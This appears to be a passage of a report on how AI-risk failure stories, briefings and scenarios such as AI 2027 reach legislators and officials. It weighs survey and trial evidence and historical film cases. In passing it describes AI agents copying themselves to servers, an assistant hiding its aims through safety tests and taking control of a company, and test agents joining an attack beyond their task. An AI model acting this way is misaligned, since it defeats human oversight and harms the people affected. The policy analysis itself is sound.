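Officials receive far more than they can read. Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, cite an older study in which policymakers said they read 27% of the material they received in detail and never got to 35%. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, invited 7,387 US state and territorial legislators to an online survey and got 623 usable responses after eight reminder emails and three rounds of phone calls. Half of the legislators who received something to read spent less than about 1.7 minutes on it, although the texts were 521 to 906 words long. In that time, a legislator would read only a small part of *Agentic Mess*.

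An aide often reads a text first and decides whether the legislator sees it. The aide may also have to summarize it in a few sentences and say where it came from. A story written by a novelist and some volunteers is hard to defend in a committee, whatever its merits.

Dodson and colleagues surveyed 331 local officials about what determines the issues they work on. About 92% rated data on their own area as important or very important, and the same share said this of constituents' needs or opinions. Cost-effectiveness (89%) and scientific evidence (81%) followed, while only 44% gave their personal interest that rating. The answers at least show which reasons officials expect to have to give for their choices, though elected officials have an obvious incentive to rank voters above themselves in a survey.

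Legislators and their staff also need a specific request, which failure stories often lack. The request could be to ask a question, seek a briefing or propose an amendment, since one legislator can rarely pass a law alone.

Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators may distrust other people's stories because they use stories strategically themselves. They did not test this, but it is plausible for politicians who have chosen a sympathetic constituent to mention in a speech.

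Campaigners who would happily read a long scenario can easily misjudge whether legislators would read it too. In *Comparison of Research Framing Preferences and Information Use of State Legislators*, Morshed, Dodson and colleagues (2017) surveyed 265 state legislators and 77 cancer control advocates. The advocates said they looked for and used information more often than the legislators did, while the legislators made more use of legislative research bureaus, the offices that answer their policy questions.

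### Cancer screening, in stories and in figures

In 2009, Brownson and colleagues gave state policymakers one of four short briefs about mammography, the X-ray screening for breast cancer. Each brief focused on either a story or data, and gave figures for either the whole state or a local area. The 291 respondents, 35% of those approached, were legislators, legislative staff and executive-branch administrators from six states. They rated the briefs on five-point scales.

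All three groups found the briefs understandable and credible, with average ratings between 4.3 and 4.5, but were less sure they would use them. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, a systematic review that includes this trial, reports average ratings of 3.3 to 3.4 for likely use, with little or no difference between stories and data.

That average combines groups that responded differently. Staff found the story with state-level figures most useful, while legislators preferred the data-focused brief with state-level figures. Aides may want an example to put in a speech, and legislators may want to know whether the numbers justify a vote, but this is a guess. The result is also fragile. Each combination of the three groups and four briefs had only about 24 people, and the differences were only moderately significant (p = 0.041 for staff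 and 0.018 for legislators) in a trial with several outcomes. The result is a reason to test a text on both staff and legislators, but it doesn't establish what staff prefer in general.

Breast cancer is also an easier subject than AI risk because legislators already know that it kills people. A story about one patient only has to make that problem vivid, while a failure story has to convince them that the problem is real.

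### The story of Alisha and Jason

Winett and colleagues ran a larger trial, with more discouraging results. In late 2019, they randomly assigned legislators to four groups. The first read a plain argument for state spending on childcare. The second read the same argument told through Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who can't find affordable care for their two children. The third read the plain argument and a shortened story, and the fourth read nothing.

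The table compares the full story with no message and with the plain argument, in points on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p below 0.05).

| Outcome | Story against no message | Story against plain argument |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policies | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Intention to act | −0.36* | −0.24 |
| Beliefs in favour of the policies | −0.30 | −0.37* |
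| Beliefs against the policies | +0.42* | +0.49* |

The story did worse in every comparison in the table. The second row matters most for policy attention because it measures how likely legislators said they were to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask an aide for a brief. Legislators given the story scored about 0.23 SD lower on this measure than those given no message, a small difference that is only just statistically significant. The plain argument didn't significantly increase support either.

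The comparison with no message has a weakness because Winett and colleagues excluded, as planned, anyone who spent less than 20 seconds on a text. Legislators who received no text could not be excluded this way, so impatient people may have remained in that group but not in the others. The comparison with the plain argument is less affected by this problem, and there the story still did worse on beliefs, though the difference in intentions could be due to chance.

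Party mattered far more than any message. Republicans were almost three points less supportive than Democrats, while the largest message effect in the table was half a point. The story also reduced favourable beliefs more among Republicans. Liberals had little room to become more supportive, since those who called themselves fiscally liberal started at 6.36 out of 7.

The same childcare messages worked on voters when Niederdeppe, Winett and colleagues (2021) tested them on an online panel of 4,363 people in *Evidence-Based Message Strategies to Increase Public Support for State Investment*. Winett and colleagues report that in this trial the story increased support regardless of party, and did better than the plain argument among people least likely to agree at the start. A failure story that does well with the public may therefore have no effect on legislators, or put them off.

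Winett and colleagues offer several explanations. Most of the legislatures had recently debated childcare, so members may have had voting records to defend. The story also emphasized fairness to families with different means, which may appeal less to conservatives in a partisan setting. Few legislators have a record on loss of control, and in the As-If Machine trials people changed their views more on a subject they had no settled opinion about. Legislators might therefore resist a failure story less than a childcare story, at least until their parties take sides. Winett and colleagues suggest persuading constituents first, so that they can give their representatives permission to change position.

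### Feeling more and agreeing less

Dodson and colleagues ran their trial in early 2022 with mayors, councillors, county commissioners and other local officials. Each read one of four briefs on how zoning rules could reduce obesity. The first was a conventional plain-language summary, and the second presented risks with simple comparisons and pictures. The third described people in similar situations, one living where the rules allow only single-family houses and another living where homes and other uses mix. The fourth combined the second and third.

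| Share of officials who agreed | Conventional | Risk | Story | Risk and story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It affected me emotionally | 26% | 28% | 39% | 36% |
| It gives a strong reason to act | 59% | 52% | 32% | 42% |
| I am likely to use it | 43% | 47% | 37% | 40% |

Officials were much less likely to see a strong reason to act in the story than in the conventional summary, and this difference, in the middle row, is the only significant one. The story may have moved more of them emotionally, but chance could explain that difference and the small differences in likely use. Only about 4% of invited officials finished the survey, so those who like reading research may be overrepresented.

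Dodson and colleagues strongly recommend using local data in briefs. Officials who valued such data had about seven times the odds of saying they would use the brief. But only about 25 officials did not call local data important or very important, and the true odds ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 53. The trial also did not vary the amount of local data, so it can't show that adding any makes a brief more useful. Brownson and colleagues did vary it, and the state-level versions did best with state legislators and their staff. Together, the two trials suggest that officials want figures for the area they govern.

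This is difficult for anyone warning about loss of control, because a state can't count AI takeovers the way it can count women who have missed a screening. The closest substitutes are reports of real incidents and facts about which local agencies rely on AI, but neither measures the risk of losing control.

Results can also depend on what researchers ask. The review that covers Brownson and colleagues' trial also describes a study by Dobbins and colleagues in public health departments. After 18 months, the departments did not report giving research more weight in a recent decision, but those that had received tailored messages reported a significant increase in evidence-based policies and programmes.

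### An email about AI

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on a link and who registered for or attended a webinar.

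Compared with the control group, engagement was 34% higher with a story and 28% higher with expert information. These are relative increases, not the share of offices that responded. Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories do as well as expert information. An email about ethics attracted as much interest as one about economic competition, regardless of party.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives as examples the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error and the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Neither is a failure story. The first is a real event and the second is closer to a theme than a plot, and a legislator could look up both.

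The trial measures policy attention directly, which is rare, but only its early steps, from clicking on a link to attending a webinar. Neither shows agreement, and since the emails went to offices, an aide may have done the clicking. States that had not yet passed a law on AI responded more, which fits the idea that newcomers are easier to interest. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also responded more, which is less welcome because part-time legislators with few staff probably need outside information most. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when a message about AI had less competition in an inbox.

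This result is compatible with Winett and colleagues' finding. A story may get a message opened and still fail as a reason to act.

### Briefings on extinction

Some campaigners prefer to talk to legislators directly. Gabriel Alfour devised the Direct Institutional Plan of ControlAI, the British campaign group whose own videos had few viewers. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (February 2026), he reports that ControlAI briefed over 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. He also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

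Alfour describes four steps: getting attention, giving information, persuading and prompting action. ControlAI gets legislators' attention with cold emails and informs them in person. He says it skips persuasion because people already care about staying alive, and that most legislators had never heard of the risk. Other organisations had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and he regards the 112 supporters as proof that the warning was wrong.

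The number of signatories is good evidence that many politicians will put their names to such a campaign, but weaker evidence of what they believe. According to a comment under *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, the statement they signed mentions extinction only as a warning from prize-winning scientists and company heads. It also praises specialised AI, says that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and calls on the government to keep a promise to regulate. A politician could sign it without expecting people to lose control of AI.

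The same commenter counted only 35 MPs among the supporters, about 5% of the 650 in the House of Commons. The others sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. For comparison, 33 MPs had signed a motion on the dangers of chatbots, especially to children. The commenter then looked up five of the 35 MPs and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. In that speech Lake cited evidence at length, describing experiments by Apollo, which tests AI models for worrying behaviour.

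Alfour replied that his post was not an impact report. Another commenter argued that signing a vague statement is easy, but that legislators would have to accept the whole argument to pass a law that costs companies a lot of money. Alfour answered that he wants a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. This is a sensible way to measure progress, and by that measure a signature is an early step. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another forum post, points out that Britain's AI bill has stalled even though 89% of the public want an independent regulator with real powers.

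ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of the US Congress and staff since mid-2025. The figure combines the two groups, so it doesn't show how many members were briefed.

The head of another think tank that briefs officials similarly argued in 2026 that a large majority of the people who organise AI summits or work on AI at international bodies have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, though some have had one and dismissed it. By his count, 40 members of Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. Like Alfour, he is an advocate who would benefit if donors believed him, which he acknowledges.

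Alfour considers persuasion the easiest step, while the think-tank head expects almost nothing from a single half-hour meeting and wants officials to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. They may have different results in mind. A meeting can be enough to win a signature but not to make a minister put AI ahead of the health service.

### What a meeting adds

None of this is evidence that stories work on legislators. Alfour says he most often shares a statement on extinction risk signed by heads of AI companies and leading academics. Expert opinion did not sway members of the public in AI Impacts' polls, but a legislator can use a famous name to justify an unusual position.

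A meeting also has its own effects, because the legislator can ask questions, the visitor can adapt the request, and a person is harder to ignore than an attachment. Scott, Collier and colleagues note in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* that policymakers are most likely to use research when it is timely, relevant and brief and when they can discuss it with someone. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably also more open to the subject than those who delete the email. ControlAI's figures include no comparison group, so they can't separate these influences.

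*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) used a better design, which Zelizer describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills in a Southern state legislature, met about 75 legislators, and briefed each of them on four bills picked at random, so each legislator's positions on those four can be compared with their positions on the other twelve. The Niskanen Center calls the findings optimistic. Legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow when those colleagues change their minds.

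Zelizer worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, so the people he met had some reason to trust him. An outside group that wants to ban superintelligence doesn't start with that advantage, so it may not gain more from informing one respected committee member than from reaching twenty others.

A researcher could extend this design to test what a story contributes. Half of the offices would get a meeting and half an email, and within each half, some would get a failure story and others a plain argument of the same length. If the offices that got the story later asked more parliamentary questions than those that got the argument, in both halves, the difference could be attributed to the story.

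### Putting officials inside the plot

In a wargame, officials have to act within the story. The organisers write an opening situation, such as a company's AI agent having copied itself to servers in three countries. They give each participant a role, for example interior minister or head of the company, and a limited time to decide what to do. An umpire rules on the consequences, and the next round starts from there. Afterwards, everyone discusses the decisions.

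Having officials play through the scenario addresses a weakness of *Agentic Mess*, in which governments fail to coordinate only because the story was written that way. Players might coordinate well, which would show the organisers that this step needs a better explanation. If nobody in the room has the authority to order a shutdown, the officials can check afterwards whether that is also true in real life.

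The umpire's rulings still depend on what the organisers believe about AI. If they assume that the agent always escapes, the players will lose however well they play, and may then overestimate how likely escape is. A wargame also takes hours of an official's time, whereas most of the legislators in Winett and colleagues' study would not spend two minutes on a text.

To test whether the game worked, a researcher could ask officials, before the game and some months after it, who could order an AI system's shutdown and what their own office would do on the first day. Other officials would get an ordinary briefing of the same length and answer the same questions. Better answers would show understanding, and a revised emergency plan would show policy attention. A feedback form at the end of the day would be of little use, because officials can enjoy the game without it having succeeded.

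Scenario scrutiny takes fewer resources, because one person can do it at a desk. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has challenged people who have policy proposals to spell them out and test them by writing a scenario in which they take effect. The writer follows the policy step by step, asking who acts at each point and why. One check is whether the plan depends on a major actor behaving against its own interests. The group counts that against a plan but doesn't reject it outright, since there may be a good argument that the actor will behave that way.

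One reader objected that governments often act out of pride or on a whim, so a policy that fits everyone's interests could still fail. Another wanted each scenario to make clear who has the power to decide, overrule others and enforce the rules. The second point is especially useful to officials, who know more about such powers than most AI researchers do.

A third reader asked who was supposed to receive the results. The AI Futures Project replied that authors should generally publish them. Its own priorities are first to be right, second to explain its ideas to a wide audience, and perhaps third to explain them to powerful groups. It talks to people in government, and J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, has said that he read AI 2027. But after someone tests a proposal and posts it on a blog, an aide still has to choose to show it to the legislator.

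*A Friendly Face* shows how the method works. Suppose a law required companies to prove that an AI is not deceptive before they release it. In the story, every test of Friendlyface finds no deception. A regulator with no better tests would have to either accept these results, and the law would change nothing, or refuse every new model, and the government would probably give in to the companies' lobbying.

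A law could automatically delay a release when a company's safety staff formally objects. The safety team in the story does object in time, and under this law it wouldn't have to prove anything. But managers might respond by hiring people who never object, so the law would also have to protect the staff's independence. An official can follow this reasoning without deciding how likely deceptive alignment is.

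### *A Friendly Face* on one page

The following brief is an invented example for a US state legislator. The sender would fill in the square brackets.

> **When an AI company's own safety staff object to a launch**
>
> From [name, organisation, main funder, telephone number]. We campaign for stricter rules on AI.
>
> **Our request.** Please ask the legislative research bureau whether any official in this state could delay the release of an AI product after the developer's own safety staff had formally objected, and under which law.
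>
> **What has happened.** In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had received an alert on 27 June and let the tests continue. Outside investigators found that agents often noted that the attack went beyond their task. This doesn't show that an AI can hide its aims for months. [Link to the investigators' report.]
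>
> **What could happen (fiction).** A new AI assistant passes every safety test. The company's safety team still objects, because an AI that was hiding its aims would pass too. The managers fear a rival and will cancel the launch only if the team proves the danger. It can't, and the launch breaks no law. A year later, the directors are taking orders from the assistant.
>
> **What the story assumes.** An AI can acquire a hidden aim in training, and tests can miss it. Experts disagree about how likely this is. We put it at [range]. The story also assumes that no law allows a delay, which the research bureau can check.
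>
> **In this state.** [Number] public agencies use AI assistants to [tasks]. [Source.]

The findings support some parts of this page better than others.

| Part of the brief | Reason for it | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and interest | Winett and colleagues suspect that legislators distrust stories told to win them over. | Openness may reduce distrust, or confirm it. |
| Request at the top | Officials read little in detail. One legislator can make this request alone, and legislators already use research bureaus. | A small first step may not lead to a larger one. |
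| Real incident before the story | Officials in Dodson and colleagues' trial seldom saw a strong reason to act in the story brief. | The incident seemed to persuade Engagious' focus groups, but they were not officials. |
| Very short story | Staff in the cancer-screening trial liked a story with state figures. | A short story may avoid the harm that the longer childcare story did. |
| Assumptions and a range | Detail can make a plot seem likelier than it is. | Officials may trust the sender more, or stop at "experts disagree". |
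| State figures | Local officials say they want data on their own area. | Figures on everyday use may turn the discussion to everyday harms. |

The brief leaves out most of what makes *A Friendly Face* enjoyable, including the finance chief's confession at the mountain retreat. A campaigner could save that scene for the meeting. It would take twenty seconds to tell, and an official could ask whether anything like it has happened.

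The request also makes the brief easy to test. The sender could leave the fictional paragraph and its assumptions out of a random half of the copies, then ask each office a month later whether it had contacted the research bureau.

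## Four cases in which a story reached high officials

Claims about how stories affect high officials rest on single cases, because researchers can't run randomized experiments on such officials. Two films from 1983, *WarGames* and *The Day After*, are among the best-known cases, and accounts of their effect on Ronald Reagan partly inspired the AI Safety Camp project. Campaigners against autonomous weapons took the short film *Slaughterbots* to the United Nations in 2017, and the US vice-president has said that he read AI 2027. For each case we can ask what the officials saw, what they are on record as doing afterwards, and what else could explain their actions.

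### *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and starts what he takes to be a game about nuclear war. The computer, which the military has put in control of its missiles, nearly launches them. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*.

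MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* describes a White House meeting on 8 June with cabinet members and congressmen. Reagan put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen *WarGames*. Nobody had, so he told them the plot. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen.

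According to Kaplan (2016), a journalist who wrote a history of cyberwar, Vessey came back a week later and said the problem was "much worse than you think". Several agencies produced memos and studies, and Reagan signed a classified directive, NSDD-145, 15 months after he asked his question. The Modern War Institute at West Point gives the directive's title as the National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security.

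New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction influencing policy in Washington. The case has a named official, a question, an answer and a signed document, which is more than most such stories have. But New America, MEL Magazine, The War Zone and the Modern War Institute all rely on Kaplan for the link between the film and the policy, so they don't confirm it independently. A historian could check it by searching the agencies' memos for references to the president's request.

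The speed of Vessey's answer suggests that the film was not the only cause. Nobody could examine the country's most sensitive computers from scratch in a week, so people in the government must already have known that the computers were vulnerable. Computer scientists had warned about this since the 1960s. In 1977 Jimmy Carter had signed a directive on protecting telecommunications, which Reagan's directive later replaced. In the summer of 1983 the public learned that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

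The government would therefore probably have tightened its rules eventually without the film. The film most plausibly made this happen sooner. A president who might never have read a memo on computer security asked about it in front of his advisers, which gave the officials who knew the answer a reason to put it in writing.

Reagan also responded to only part of the plot. He asked about the break-in, not about the decision to let a machine control the missiles, which is closer to what people worried about loss of control would have wanted him to notice. A directive on computer security doesn't support the joke in MEL Magazine's subtitle that we can thank the film's star for the lack of accidental nuclear wars. The break-in was easier to act on because the Pentagon could say whether it was possible and the president could order better protection. If a president asked today whether an AI could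 hide its aims throughout testing, advisers could describe some experiments within a week, but they would disagree about the answer.

Reagan was also an unusual viewer. He was a former actor who watched films at weekends, and three months earlier he had asked scientists to develop weapons that could shoot down missiles from space.

Attention from policymakers doesn't guarantee a good policy either. The directive gave the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, a large role in protecting computers outside the military. Many people in Congress and business objected, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that made a different agency responsible for protecting most civilian government computers.

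### *The Day After*

*The Day After* is a television film in which nuclear missiles hit Kansas and the survivors slowly die of radiation sickness. Reagan watched a tape of it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, nearly six weeks before ABC broadcast it. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed".

Reagan's diary is better evidence than most because he wrote it at the time and not for a campaigner. But in the same entry he concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. He had already believed in deterrence before he saw the film. The entry records strong emotion and concern but no change of policy.

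Other events over those years make it hard to credit the film with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of land-based missiles. People who claim a larger effect for the film usually cite this treaty.

| Date | Event | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scraps its own. | The central idea of the treaty is two years older than the film. |
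| October 1983 | Reagan watches the film. | |
| November 1983 | The new American missiles begin to arrive in Europe, and Soviet negotiators walk out of the talks. | Reagan carried on with his existing plan. |
| November 1983 | NATO rehearses a nuclear war, and reports later reach Washington that the exercise alarmed Soviet officials. | Reagan had another reason to fear a war by mistake. |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes the Soviet leader. | The other side now had a leader who wanted an agreement. |
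| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty. | More than four years have passed since Reagan saw the film. |

A more modest claim is that the film contributed to the friendlier tone Reagan took towards the Soviet Union in a speech in January 1984. The timing fits this claim better, but the NATO exercise and the start of an election year could also explain the change in tone. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, so the film may have strengthened a feeling he already had, which would still matter, though nobody can measure how much.

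About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast on 20 November. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed people before and after it and found very little change in their opinions on nuclear policy. Other researchers found that viewers thought about nuclear war more or became less hopeful of surviving it. A film can evidently upset a large audience without changing what viewers want the government to do, as the letters from 2050 did with American parents.

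The broadcast may also have changed few opinions because viewers already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible. People who watch a film about losing control of AI have more to learn, so such a film may change more opinions. ABC also followed the film with an interview in which the secretary of state, George Shultz, defended the administration's policy, and then with a panel discussion. Hearing a reply within minutes may have weakened the film's effect on viewers, as counterarguments seemed to do in AI Impacts' polls.

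### *Slaughterbots*

The Future of Life Institute made *Slaughterbots* with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. It opens with a businessman on stage showing an audience a palm-sized drone. The drone recognises a face, flies at its target and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of such drones to kill politicians and students. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the technology behind the drones already exists and that there is still time to stop such weapons.

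Campaigners showed the film in Geneva in November 2017, the same week that a group of government experts on autonomous weapons first met there. The experts met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The film's makers wanted rules on autonomous weapons and brought it to the place where diplomats were discussing them, whereas *WarGames* reached Reagan as entertainment.

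The subject was already on the agenda before the film came out. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the treaty's members agreed to discuss it in 2013 and held informal meetings in each of the next three years. Many of the diplomats had heard the arguments before, and some had instructions from their governments that a film could not change.

The talks have produced no binding rules since. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report after three years of work. According to a United Nations transcript, the group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that countries agreed at a conference in November to work on a possible accord by 2028. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other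 countries to open negotiations on a rulebook failed. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue for a 14th year.

This does not prove that the film failed. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so even if a film persuaded 127 governments, the remaining one could block an agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

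The 100 countries can't be credited to the film either, because campaigners, the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross also asked for rules, and autonomous weapons came closer to ordinary use over the same period. Researchers could learn more by comparing the statements each delegation made before and after November 2017. If the film influenced delegates, they should have begun to talk about small drones, face recognition and attacks on civilians, whatever position they took.

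Reagan could sign a directive alone, so a film only had to reach him. A campaigner who wants an international agreement on AI has to persuade the governments that expect to gain most from the technology, as the makers of *Slaughterbots* had to.

### How the authors made AI 2027

AI 2027 is a forecast, so it is only an indirect test of failure stories. In an interview with Sun (2025), *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo described how the team made the forecast.

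He and the forecaster Eli Lifland started work on the scenario, and three others joined over the following months. By his estimate, it took the five of them more than half a year of full-time work. His earlier forecast, *What 2026 looks like*, had taken him about two months of half-time work.

They wrote one period at a time, starting with the end of 2024. For 2025 and 2026 they relied heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the story's 2027, AI systems speed up AI research, and past trends become a poorer guide. At that point they paused to play wargames and took ideas from what the players did.

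In one game, the players asked their advanced AIs to build a working lie detector. The American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's officials every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made an agreement much easier to trust. The president also used the machine to test his own people's loyalty, and the game ended with a coup and a countercoup. The game didn't show that such a machine is likely, but it raised a possibility that Kokotajlo says the five-person team had not thought of before.

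More than 100 people, including think-tank staff in Washington and some congressional aides, commented on a full draft of the scenario in December 2024. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more engaging. The authors published it in April 2025 with two endings, a "race" in which development continues and a "slowdown".

They also published separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff (how fast AI would improve once it did the research), the goals AIs might have, and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says that many people missed these supplements, which he thinks are what make the scenario more than a "cool story". Despite the work that went into the research, readers who saw only the story, or only 80,000 Hours' film of it, had little way to distinguish it from well-informed fiction.

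### What Vance took from it

In May 2025, J. D. Vance recorded an interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* while in Rome for the new pope's inaugural Mass (Catholic World Report, 2025). Douthat had already interviewed Kokotajlo. Vance said he had not listened to that conversation but had read the paper.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know. He wondered whether China would pause too, and feared that Americans might otherwise end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

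Admirers of AI 2027 thought this was a remarkable result for one piece of writing. American officials had treated almost every new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, yet the vice-president discussed a pause over loss of control without dismissing it. One admirer argued that the vice-president's question about China was reasonable, since any plan for a pause has to answer it.

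Critics thought Vance had instead taken the story as a warning about losing a race. One blamed the plot, saying that the contest between an American company and its Chinese rival drives most of the action and takes attention away from safety. The critic added that the story makes it seem that only an American AI might turn out safe, so that winning and staying safe become the same aim.

The text gives this criticism some support. In the excerpt that Manuel reposted, China steals the leading American model in February 2027. When the company shows that model to the government, officials are most interested in its use in cyberwarfare, so AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The company's safety team has already found that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, but that is not why AI moves up the list. This may well be meant as a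 warning about how officials think, but an official could also read it as a description of sensible priorities.

But the scenario can't have given Vance his concern about China. ChinaTalk's *Vance on China Econ and AI*, apparently written when he was a candidate for vice-president, describes him as a strong supporter of the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and says he treated industry as a matter of national security. In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 appeared, he warned at a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*).

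Vance's answer in Rome was more open than his Paris speech, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the speech was about ordinary regulation and Douthat asked about an emergency. Douthat also brought up the pause himself, so Vance's willingness to discuss it shows less about what he remembered from the scenario than it first seems to. The interview is good evidence that AI 2027 got his attention and that he could talk about loss of control, but poor evidence that the scenario changed his view.

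Vance's reasons for reading it may not apply to other stories either. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and had a record of good predictions, and a well-known columnist had interviewed him. He also told Sun that the scenario depicts Vance winning the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't claim to know that Vance will run, but a politician might want to read a widely discussed story in which he becomes president. The AI Safety Camp team had none of these advantages.

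Another forum reader was impressed that Vance had engaged with the scenario, but warned that this was still far from his changing his actions or priorities because of it. The reader thought research and good writing had taken AI 2027 about as far as they could. To go further, its authors would have to meet perhaps 100 to 1,000 important people, learn what constrains them, and answer basic questions such as why programmers can't simply write in the goals they want.

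Nobody has traced an American policy to Vance's reading, and the clearest consequences are smaller. Alexander gave a $30,000 grant to Bengüsu Özcan, of the Centre for Future Generations, to help produce similar scenarios and explain them to European policymakers. His announcement, reposted as *AI Futures Project*, says that the American reception of AI 2027 had been encouraging. Vance's remark has also helped the authors get attention for later work. When they published a sequel in July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) mentioned that he had read the first one.

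### The cost of dates

The dates in AI 2027 helped make it famous, but Kokotajlo expected them to cause trouble. He told Sun that 2027 would be "a mess", because the team would have got some things right and some wrong, and people who had made no predictions would criticise the mistakes.

In January 2026 newspapers reported that he had moved his forecast to a later date. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, he now expected AI systems to take longer to code autonomously and so speed up their own development. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) reported that he expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in 2034.

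The second article also says that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. The scenario contains no such prediction. Its AIs are still improving in the second half of that year, and one of its two endings avoids the catastrophe. The authors had also warned that their uncertainty increases greatly after 2026, and that progress during 2027 might be up to about five times slower or faster than they described. At the slowest pace, the advances described for 2027 would take until the end of 2031. A journalist in a hurry could remember the year in the title but miss these details, as well as the difference between the authors' most likely storyline and their median date.

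Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, had disliked the scenario from the start. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He says that events could conceivably follow its plot but are far more likely not to. Kokotajlo agrees on this point, and told Sun that the chance of this exact scenario is extremely small.

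They disagree about what the change of date implies. Marcus argues that the United States has built its AI policy and much of its economy around the belief that human-level AI is imminent, and that the change shows this belief was a fantasy. That goes too far, because someone whose median date is 2034 still thinks superintelligence is as likely as not to arrive by then, which would leave governments little time to prepare. Marcus also offers no evidence that AI 2027, rather than the companies' own announcements, persuaded anyone in Washington.

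His article does report that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy, had noticed the new date and was, in Marcus's words, "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods". Marcus is a critic who had an interest in the scenario's failure, and Krishnan may have put it more mildly. But if Krishnan did feel misled, the authors had lost credibility with one of the few officials who could act on their advice. An official who feels deceived may be less open to the authors' next story than one who merely found the first dull.

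The AI Futures Project responded by grading the scenario's predictions for 2025. Early in 2026, it estimated, very roughly, that measurable progress was running at 65% of the pace the scenario described. If that pace continued, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen a little over three years after it. That is later than in the story, but much closer to it than the headlines suggest. The project also judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on course. In the spring of 2026, it moved its own forecast dates somewhat earlier again.

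The 65% figure can also mislead. In the scenario, progress speeds up because AI systems take over more of the research, so if that happens later, everything that depends on it would come later too. The acceleration might also be weaker or stronger than in the scenario.

Grading a story is also partly a matter of taste. According to the scenario, by late 2025 companies update their models so frequently that it no longer makes much sense to speak of finishing training. One reader gave this a B or B− because the scenario doesn't define "frequently". The same reader took the scenario to mean that a company would keep its best coding agent to itself for at least four months and make a great deal of progress in secret, but guessed that customers were actually getting the best agents after about a month. Such differences hardly affect an average of test scores, but they matter to policy because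 officials would need stronger disclosure rules if companies hid their best systems.

The gradings would be more convincing if outsiders did them, using criteria the authors had set before publication. Even so, the gradings give an official some way to judge the authors.

### Whether a scenario can help bring itself about

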